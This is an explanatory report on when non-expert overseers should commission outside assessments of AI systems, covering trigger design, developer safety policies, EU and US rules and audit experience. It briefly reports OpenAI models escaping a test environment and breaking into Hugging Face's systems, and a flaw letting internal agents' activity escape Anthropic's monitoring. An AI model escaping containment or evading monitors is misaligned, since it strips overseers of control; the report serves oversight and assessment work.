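# When to Call for Outside Assessment of an AI System: Signals, Thresholds and Procedure

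## What outside assessment is and who has to call for it

An outside assessment of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of the organisation behind it, by people independent of the developer (the company that trained the AI model), the vendor (the company that sold the system, sometimes also the developer) and the organisation that operates it. Hospitals, city governments, schools and charities run many AI systems that they bought rather than built. The person who answers for such a system is often a manager or an official with no training in machine learning. In this report, an overseer is a person or body that is responsible for an AI system but lacks the expertise to evaluate it.

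### Who the overseers are

Many of the people who have to call for outside assessment work in city purchasing offices. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. The employees included a director of procurement, a chief privacy officer and a human resources manager. Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves, so they had to take what vendors offered.

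In hospitals, responsibility for evaluating AI falls mostly to committees and managers. ASTP, the US federal office for health information technology, analysed a 2024 survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI in their electronic records, for example to estimate a patient's risk of readmission. When asked who was accountable for evaluating this software, 66% of those hospitals named a dedicated committee, 60% department heads, 55% a senior executive and 41% their IT staff. Most hospitals checked their models in some way, but 15% answered "don't know" about checks for accuracy and 21% about checks for bias, even though the chief information officer typically completed the survey.

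Board members are further removed from the system, since they usually judge it from managers' summaries. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) describes governing predictive models as an emerging priority for hospital boards and lists bias, declining accuracy and integration errors among the reasons. A school official who approves an AI tutoring program, or a trustee whose charity puts a chatbot on its helpline, is in much the same position.

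### Why an overseer can notice a fault but not settle it

Overseers and their staff know the work well enough to notice errors. A benefits clerk recognises a wrong refusal, and a ward nurse knows when alerts keep going off for patients who are fine. Assessing an error means finding out how often it happens, what causes it and whether the same cause could do worse damage elsewhere. The cause might be an unannounced vendor update, a change in the people applying, staff using the tool in a way nobody planned for, or chance. Telling these apart takes controlled tests, logs and version history, and the vendor holds much of this.

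The city employees had this problem. Some did not know what to ask, including one team that bought a chatbot service without discussing with the vendor that chatbots can make things up. Others asked but could not use the answer. A privacy specialist described requesting a vendor's R-squared value (the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for) and wondering, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Vendors measured performance on their own datasets, so nobody could compare products, and some refused to give any figures. Johnson and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, and their sample was mostly large cities, so the problem is probably worse in small towns.

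An overseer can still do some checks itself. In one of the cities, the vendor of a gunshot detection system neither shared performance figures nor explained how to assess the system, but the department worked out its own measures and monitored it. Such checks can show that a system is performing badly, but they rarely show why.

### What kinds of assessment there are

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey of the field for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people often use "audit", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. It recommended starting from the purpose of the exercise. An overseer will encounter six main kinds of assessment.

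- A model evaluation runs the model on a set of inputs and scores the results. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) boils a safety evaluation down to one question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?"
- An audit checks claims and practices against a standard. For the most capable ("frontier") systems, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices, on the basis of deep access to non-public information.
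- In red-teaming, testers attack the system on purpose to draw out harmful outputs or weaknesses. A search for harms that nobody foresaw needs many different testers, as Bogen points out, while a test of one particular safeguard may need a few specialists.
- An embedded assessment puts evaluators inside the developer, with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, date the first to March 2026, when one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its own AI agents.
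- An incident investigation reconstructs a single failure. METR and Redwood Research, a second research group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026, after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.
- Governments also have evaluators of their own, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside a ministry. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the UK and US institutes on testing. The UK institute also publishes methods: Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, showed that a statistical technique for analysing test items can reveal that a different model now sits behind the same interface.

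An overseer can commission only some of these. Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, so no county or school district can order an embedded assessment of OpenAI. It can usually commission an evaluation or a red-teaming exercise on the system it has bought, or an audit of its own use of that system.

Work inside the developers still matters to outside assessment, because some faults start there. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss risks that depend on the procedures and controls around it, such as uses the company's monitors don't cover. Such access has widened quickly. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and in November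 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Apollo's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), says its team of six will stay for four months. An overseer's part is to read what the evaluators publish.

A report's worth depends on how independent the assessors were. Bogen looks at who controlled which systems the assessors examined, which questions they could ask and whether the findings were made public. Payment also matters. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, separates independent third-party evaluation from work by "second parties" under contract, which includes a report from a firm that the vendor hired.

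### Signals, thresholds and triggers

In an invented case, a county office has bought an AI assistant that sorts 2,000 benefit claims a month. Each month staff re-check a random 200 by hand and normally find four (2%) seriously wrong. Because the sample is random, the error rate should be about the same among the rest. So in a normal month the assistant gets roughly 40 claims seriously wrong, and staff see four of them.

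Then one month the re-check finds more than four errors. The office manager is an overseer in the full sense because she can count the errors but cannot tell whether the extra ones come from bad luck, a new claim form, an unannounced update or a real defect.

Her count is a signal, something an overseer can observe that bears on whether the system has a serious fault or risk. A cluster of complaints from claimants would be another. A threshold is the level at which a signal requires action. A trigger combines a signal, a threshold and a required action, all agreed in advance by the people concerned. For example, they might agree that the office will ask for an outside assessment if the monthly count reaches a certain number. Without that agreement, the manager would be choosing the threshold after seeing a worrying count, when she would have a strong incentive to explain it away.

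Triggers fail in two ways. A false alarm is a trigger that fires without a serious fault. It takes up money and staff time, and people may take the next alarm less seriously. A miss is a serious fault that sets off no trigger, and it mainly harms the claimants. The manager can reduce misses on any one signal by lowering the threshold, but she will then get more false alarms.

How much to trust an alarm depends on the base rate, which is the share of comparable systems that have serious faults, judged before anyone has seen a signal. If such faults are rare, most alarms will be false even if the trigger is decent. The county's 2%, which is easy to mistake for a base rate, is the share of claims that one system gets wrong in an ordinary month. The manager does not know the base rate for claim-sorting assistants and would have to estimate it.

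### Who picks the moment

A trigger is one way of deciding when an assessment happens. Charnock and colleagues compare four arrangements: ad hoc, periodic, event-based and unannounced. They are discussing embedded assessments, for which they would prefer evaluators to be present all the time and see the four arrangements as a stopgap. The differences between the four apply equally to an assessment that a county commissions.

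Ad hoc assessments take place when a developer and an evaluator both think one would be useful, with no promise of another. METR's three weeks at Anthropic were an example. These assessments are easy to set up, which makes them good for trying out new methods. But they are prone to a selection effect, because developers may be more willing to invite scrutiny when they expect good results. Suppose three of ten developers have a model with a serious fault that they half suspect, and only the other seven invite evaluators. Seven clean reports appear, and a reader who relies on them will conclude that no models are faulty, when three in ten are. Any base rate that an overseer takes from published assessments can therefore be too low.

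Nobody seems to have measured how strong the effect is, and Charnock and colleagues raise it only as a possibility, but the conditions for it exist. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few companies. However, METR's visit to Anthropic found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about, so an invited assessment is not guaranteed to be flattering. A county manager who receives a favourable assessment from a vendor should at least ask who chose the date of the assessment.

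Periodic assessments follow a fixed schedule, such as every three months. This prevents the developer from choosing the timing and lets evaluators check whether earlier weaknesses are gone. But it also gives the developer time to tidy up before each assessment, and a change to the system may go unassessed for a long time. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them.

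Unannounced assessments address the problem of developers tidying up before a visit. The developer knows that assessors may come within an agreed period but not when, much as food hygiene inspectors in the UK arrive without warning. These visits are hard to arrange at an AI company, where assessors may need vetting, company laptops and supervision, and developers may be less willing to accept them. The county's monthly re-check is scheduled but keeps an element of surprise, because neither the vendor nor the assistant can predict which 200 claims the staff will draw.

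Event-based assessments start when a triggering event occurs. Charnock and colleagues' examples include a major increase in a model's capabilities, new tools or permissions for it, a change in how the company monitors it, a serious incident, and evidence that a safety control has failed. These assessments send scarce evaluators to where the risk has just changed, and Charnock and colleagues recommend them as a supplement to periodic reviews. Some of the triggers occur only after the harm is done. A more serious weakness is that only the developer can see many of them, so evaluators depend on the developer to notice the event, admit that it counts and report it promptly.

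METR's pilot at Anthropic shows how well hidden such a problem can be. Changing a single software setting caused the company's monitoring system to mislabel the activity of internal AI agents, so much of it could escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. No customer could have set a trigger for it. The county manager also has a vendor between her and the developer, so she will hear of a new model version or a failed safeguard only if somebody has a duty to tell her or chooses to. Her triggers have to rest on things she can see from her office, such as the monthly count, the complaints and the vendor's answers to her questions.

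## Check which triggers companies and laws already set

AI companies and lawmakers have already written some triggers for outside assessment. The county manager cannot set any of them off, but she should know about them because, when one fires, independent evaluators may publish findings about the model inside her vendor's product at no cost to her. The wording of these triggers also shows how a trigger can fail, which helps anyone drafting a new one. For each trigger, she needs to know what fires it, who decides that it has fired, and what must happen next.

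### Anthropic's external review rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, specifies when outsiders must review the company's safety claims. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic explains how dangerous it judges its models to be, what it does about the danger, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports cover all public models, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The August 2026 report covered an internal model called "Model 2", which Anthropic had no plans to release and which appeared more powerful than its best public model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising,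 no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

At least one outside organisation must review a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted".

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses a threshold for automating AI research in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts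 for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to speed up further.

Doubling the rate of progress takes more than doubling researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold increase overall. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that if computing power keeps growing at its old pace, software efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter about equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. A company whose staff feel three times faster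 may therefore still be well below the threshold.

The second term, "significantly redacted", applies to a report if the redactions remove information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" for judging the overall risk, so that someone with only the public version could not tell whether they agreed with Anthropic. Redacting a trade secret irrelevant to the risk does not count.

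Requiring both conditions makes sense if outside review substitutes for public scrutiny. Any researcher can look for mistakes in a public report, and mistakes do less harm when the models are weak. Outside review is therefore most needed when a mistake could be very serious and the public has no way to find it.

The rule still leaves gaps. It depends only on the threshold for AI research, so crossing the policy's separate threshold for chemical and biological weapons would not make a review mandatory. A report on a highly capable model also needs no review if Anthropic publishes it in full, even though few readers could check it. And the definition refers to redactions, which leaves out evidence that the company only summarised. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 risk report, found no specific redactions to comment on but noted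 that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey.

Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. A report counts as significantly redacted if the chief executive, the board, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that it is. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report and can object. The Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect part of its board, cannot decide under this rule that a model is highly capable.

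The Trust can still request a review when neither condition is met. Anthropic added this power in version 3.2 of the policy, on 29 April 2026. The review may cover a whole report or one section, and it may be public or private. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which discusses the August report, noted that the Trust had not yet requested one.

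Once a mandatory review starts, Anthropic must give the reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, redacting only what the law or its own legal rights require. It asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, must have no financial interest in the company, and must be approved by the Trust. The reviewers assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and they may publish anything that is not confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The rule does not oblige Anthropic to act on their findings, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision about developing and releasing models.

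### What happened in 2026

METR had been reviewing parts of these reports before Anthropic declared any model highly capable. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other problems, it thought the staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the level of risk.

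*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) with the private version given to reviewers, and the two leave noticeably different impressions of the speed-up from AI. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up significant but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

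In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models of 15 July posed low catastrophic risks but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. So the public wording may have been right about whether the threshold had been crossed, but it left out how close the call was, which an outsider would need to know to decide whether to press for a review.

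METR also reviewed the section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue harmful aims of their own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a lighter exercise, based only on the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a mandatory review would not have come with a veto, so it matters to readers whether a review was mandatory.

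The larger investigation came out on 5 November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team studied results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated increase in pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included models from other companies.

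With that much uncertainty, the gap between 1.97 and 2 means very little. Whoever chooses the benchmarks and the baseline has a lot of influence over whether a company is above the threshold, even though the threshold looks exact.

Readers could not check METR's estimate for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and list much of what was missing in general terms. A mandatory review would probably not have shown the public much more, because its reviewers must also keep confidential information to themselves. Either way, an overseer has to decide how far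 to trust the judgment of people who saw the evidence.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report, and suggested that Congress ask to see the full version. The stated reason for the redactions is plausible, since Anthropic's competitors would certainly like to know how it speeds up its research. The same reason will apply to almost any good evidence about acceleration, so reports on this risk are likely to stay heavily redacted.

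### Whether a mandatory review followed

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Zinner traces how its position on the threshold changed between versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

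Some outsiders thought this was late. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, had written on 6 November that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic wrote in its 9 November document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This does not contradict the filing of the next day, because the document assessed Mythos 5.2 alone, while the prospectus also took future models into account.

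It is unclear whether a mandatory review has followed. The rule applies to risk reports, and the August report came out before the determination. The next one is due by about mid-February 2027. The wording is also a problem because "highly capable" describes a model, while the "dramatic acceleration" test describes the pace of a whole company's progress. Anthropic said it had met the test but didn't name a model, so it could argue that no report yet covers a highly capable one. But it wrote in the policy that the threshold is meant to reflect the definition of highly capable models, and its plans for that threshold include external review of risk reports. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow.

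Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause alone would not remove the need for a review, because risk reports can cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

The case shows why a trigger should allow for expectations. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend may act too late. But the earlier such a trigger fires, the harder it is for an outsider to check, because it relies more on forecasts, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share.

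A company can also move its own threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicted that if a leading developer crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, it would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic's change to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons gives this some support. The threshold once covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web pointed out that the company's models may meet the old description but not the new one. Anthropic said the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about. In November, though, it declared the research threshold met and left it in place, which counts against the prediction. An overseer who relies on a company's trigger should keep a copy of the version in force and read the change log when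 a new version appears.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave the company more discretion. If OpenAI judged that a release warranted deeper testing of dangerous capabilities, it would work with third parties to evaluate the model "when available and feasible". OpenAI therefore decided both whether the trigger was met and whether circumstances excused it from acting.

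The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. Because a model might reach such a level between rounds of testing, the company also set alert thresholds to give early warning. After an alert, the company would analyse the risk and plan a response, and it could involve outside experts as it saw fit.

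The alert threshold is worth copying. Suppose the county manager has decided that 12 serious errors in her monthly sample of 200 would justify suspending the benefits assistant. She could set a lower number at which she starts asking the vendor questions, so that she has some answers before the decision is urgent. The open-ended duty to involve outsiders is too vague to copy, because if a vendor promised her an independent test "where appropriate", she could not show that it had broken the promise.

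Of these three policies, in the versions described, only Anthropic's requires outside review once stated conditions are met. Outside review has gone further in practice than the policies require. For example, METR carried out a long investigation at Anthropic before the company had declared its threshold met. But customers cannot count on another voluntary report.

### European and American rules

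The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Under Appendix 3.5, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models unless they have a reason not to.

There are two exemptions, one for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a model whose risks the developer already understands, and one for a developer that has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. Both are reasonable, since repeating a full evaluation after every small change would waste the time of scarce evaluators, and a developer cannot appoint evaluators it cannot find. But in both cases the developer first judges whether the exemption applies. An overseer would most want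 an independent check of the claim that a new version is much like the old one. Signatories do have to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, so a regulator can question their reasoning.

The AI Act lets people outside the company start an assessment. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Act presumes that a model belongs in that category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. This is a rare numerical threshold in law, and independent researchers can sometimes estimate whether a model has passed it from what is known about the hardware and training time.

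An alert allows the Commission to use its powers, which include evaluating the model under Article 92, but does not force anyone to act. The AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert, or to check whether a developer is obeying the law when its documents are not enough to tell. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how willing the Commission is to use them.

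Illinois has chosen a simpler trigger in its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require such audits. No one has to find that a model is dangerous before an audit takes place, but a great deal can change between audits.

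### Which triggers an outsider can see

The county manager most needs to know whether she could find out, without relying on the developer, that a trigger had fired or should have fired.

| Trigger | Who decides that it has fired | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois annual audit | Nobody: the date is fixed | The date |
| AI Act, training compute above 10²⁵ operations | The developer or the Commission | A rough estimate, for some models |
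| AI Act, qualified alert | The scientific panel | Sometimes the incident or research behind the panel's concern |
| AI Act, evaluation by the AI Office | The AI Office | Whatever the Commission makes public |
| Anthropic, request by the Trust | The Trust | The review, if it is a public one |
| Anthropic, "significantly redacted" | The Trust, the board or either of two executives | That redactions exist, but not what they hide |
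| Anthropic, "highly capable" | Anthropic | Only what Anthropic or its reviewers disclose |
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 exemptions | The developer, subject to questions from the AI Office | The new model, but not necessarily the reason for an exemption |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind (2025 versions) | The developer | Only what the developer discloses |

Triggers based on a dangerous capability mostly depend on the developer's own finding. The trigger outsiders can see most easily is the date of an audit, which is not tied to danger. The scientific panel comes closest to being both independent and able to react to events. However, it deals with risks across the EU, so it is unlikely ever to consider a benefits assistant that wrongly refuses a few dozen people a month.

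Even a published finding can be easy to miss. Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold, but someone running a benefits office has no reason to read one. Zinner looked for a separate announcement in the company's newsroom and on its policy page and found none.

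## Judge what the system is used for and who could be harmed

The county manager cannot tell how capable the model behind her benefits assistant is, but she knows what her office uses it for. She can therefore base a trigger on the deployment context: what the system does, who uses it, what it has permission to do, and whom it affects.

Such a trigger can apply before anything has gone wrong. Waiting for errors makes sense when they are easy to see and correct. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for the library, somebody complains and staff fix it. But a family that wrongly loses its housing benefit may lose its home before an appeal succeeds, and if the family never appeals, the office may never learn of the error. When errors could be that serious or that hard to see, the best time for an assessment is before launch. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from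 NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, concluded that independent evaluation "may be necessary for the riskiest systems". An overseer still has to judge whether her system is one of the riskiest.

### Questions that set the level of scrutiny

The manager should first consider how badly one error could hurt someone and whether anyone could undo the harm. The office can make up a late payment within a week but cannot undo an eviction. She should consider the worst plausible result for a claimant, since the average error may be trivial.

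She also needs to know how many people the system affects and how well they could cope with a mistake. A clerk who handled 100 claims a month at the assistant's error rate would harm about 24 people a year, while the assistant harms about 480. Its errors may also share a cause and fall on one group, such as people with irregular wages. A wrong refusal does the most harm to claimants who have no savings or who struggle to read the refusal letter.

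The system's permissions determine how much damage it can do by itself. If the assistant can only suggest a decision, a person has to act before anyone loses money. If it can stop payments, one faulty update could cut off hundreds of people overnight.

Finally, she should ask whether a human can really check the decisions. Suppose one clerk has 150 hours a month to confirm the assistant's 2,000 recommendations, which allows four and a half minutes for each. If reading a claim properly takes 15 minutes, the clerk can check 600 and has to confirm the other 1,400 without reading them properly. The clerk also needs evidence that does not come from the assistant, and permission to disagree with the assistant. The office can count how often the clerk overrules the assistant. If the clerk never does in a month when the assistant got about 40 claims seriously wrong, the human check is not catching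 those errors.

### How Canada turns the answers into a trigger

Canada's federal government turns questions like these into a score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says this includes systems that only support a human decision, so a department cannot avoid the rule by having an official sign off.

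The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire. Its May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and the percentage scored puts the system at one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, usually brief and reversible, while the impact at Level IV is very high and often irreversible. Any system at Level II or above needs a peer review, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. One expert is enough at Levels II and III, but Level IV requires at least two experts and two independent reports.

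This is nearly a complete trigger, with a signal (the answers), a threshold (26%) and a required action. But departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and two of the scoring rules can hide risk.

Another 41 questions cover how the department manages the risks, and a department that gets at least 80% of those points gets 15% off its risk score. Suppose a system scores 48 risk points out of 169, or 28%, which is Level II. The discount cuts that to 40.8 points, or 24%, which is Level I, and the system no longer needs a peer review. A department that overrates its own safeguards can therefore avoid review by an outsider who might have noticed the mistake.

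The other rule is that departments should choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. On a question about risk, this makes an unknown risk count as a low one. An overseer who borrows the questionnaire should instead score every unknown as the worst case until the vendor supplies an answer.

Peer review corrects some of this. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers begin by checking the department's answers and confirming the impact level. However, a system that the department wrongly rates Level I never reaches a reviewer. Reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant experience and must declare conflicts of interest, which can include payment for the review. The guide recommends choosing them from outside the department and suggests allowing one to three months for the review. Reviewers assess the documents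 but do not necessarily reproduce the system's results, so they may miss faults that only testing would reveal. The department can reject their recommendations if it gives reasons.

### High-risk status in Europe and Washington

The EU AI Act also classifies systems by use. Its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education and policing, and includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can be high-risk too.

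High-risk status rarely triggers a requirement for outside assessment. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (roughly, the company that develops it or puts its name on it) must complete a "conformity assessment", which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this itself. An independent "notified body" must take part in assessing some biometric systems, chiefly those for which the provider has not fully applied official technical standards, and products that already need outside certification under other laws.

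A provider may also decide that its listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption. According to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments to the AI Act*, the provider must still register an exempted system, but with less detail than the original Act required. A buyer can therefore look for the entry and ask the vendor to justify the exemption.

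These duties do not apply yet. EU governments gave final approval to a delay on 29 June 2026, as Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued to US federal agencies in April 2025, classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet minimum standards for these systems, including testing before launch, a written impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet the standards must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The impact assessment needs an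 independent review, but the reviewer can be someone in the same agency who did not work on the system. That reviewer may well catch careless reasoning, but still has the same employer as the people who want the system to go ahead.

### What happened when New York required outside audits

New York City's Local Law 144 goes further by requiring independent audits. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

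Few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the first six months. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, much of which includes automated screening.

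These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer who treats the score as one of several equally weighted factors can conclude that no audit is necessary. Wright and colleagues, whose research Gerchick and colleagues summarise, use the term "null compliance" for the result, in which an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that has published no audit is breaking the law or is exempt. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* suggests that the law's scope was too narrow to change much of what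 employers do.

The audits that were published often contained little useful information. Their main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women are selected, the ratio for women is 0.9, above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. But suppose another 40 women applied without stating their sex, and only five of them were selected. The true rate for women is then 50 out of 140, and the ratio falls to 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often hide a ratio below 0.8. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so even a very low one does not oblige an employer to stop using the tool.

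Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of DCWP's first two years of enforcing the law. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. The department also needed expertise to decide whether companies had broken the law, but it had not consulted the city's own technology office.

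DCWP has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. Compliance may improve as a result. But the first two years show that a mandatory audit achieves little if the people it is meant to check decide whether they need one and nobody competent reads the results.

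### Loosening scrutiny as experience grows

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

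The state had used a similar schedule for an earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and would then sample about 10%. Counting each class separately is a good idea because success with blood pressure pills is weak evidence of how the system will handle antidepressants.

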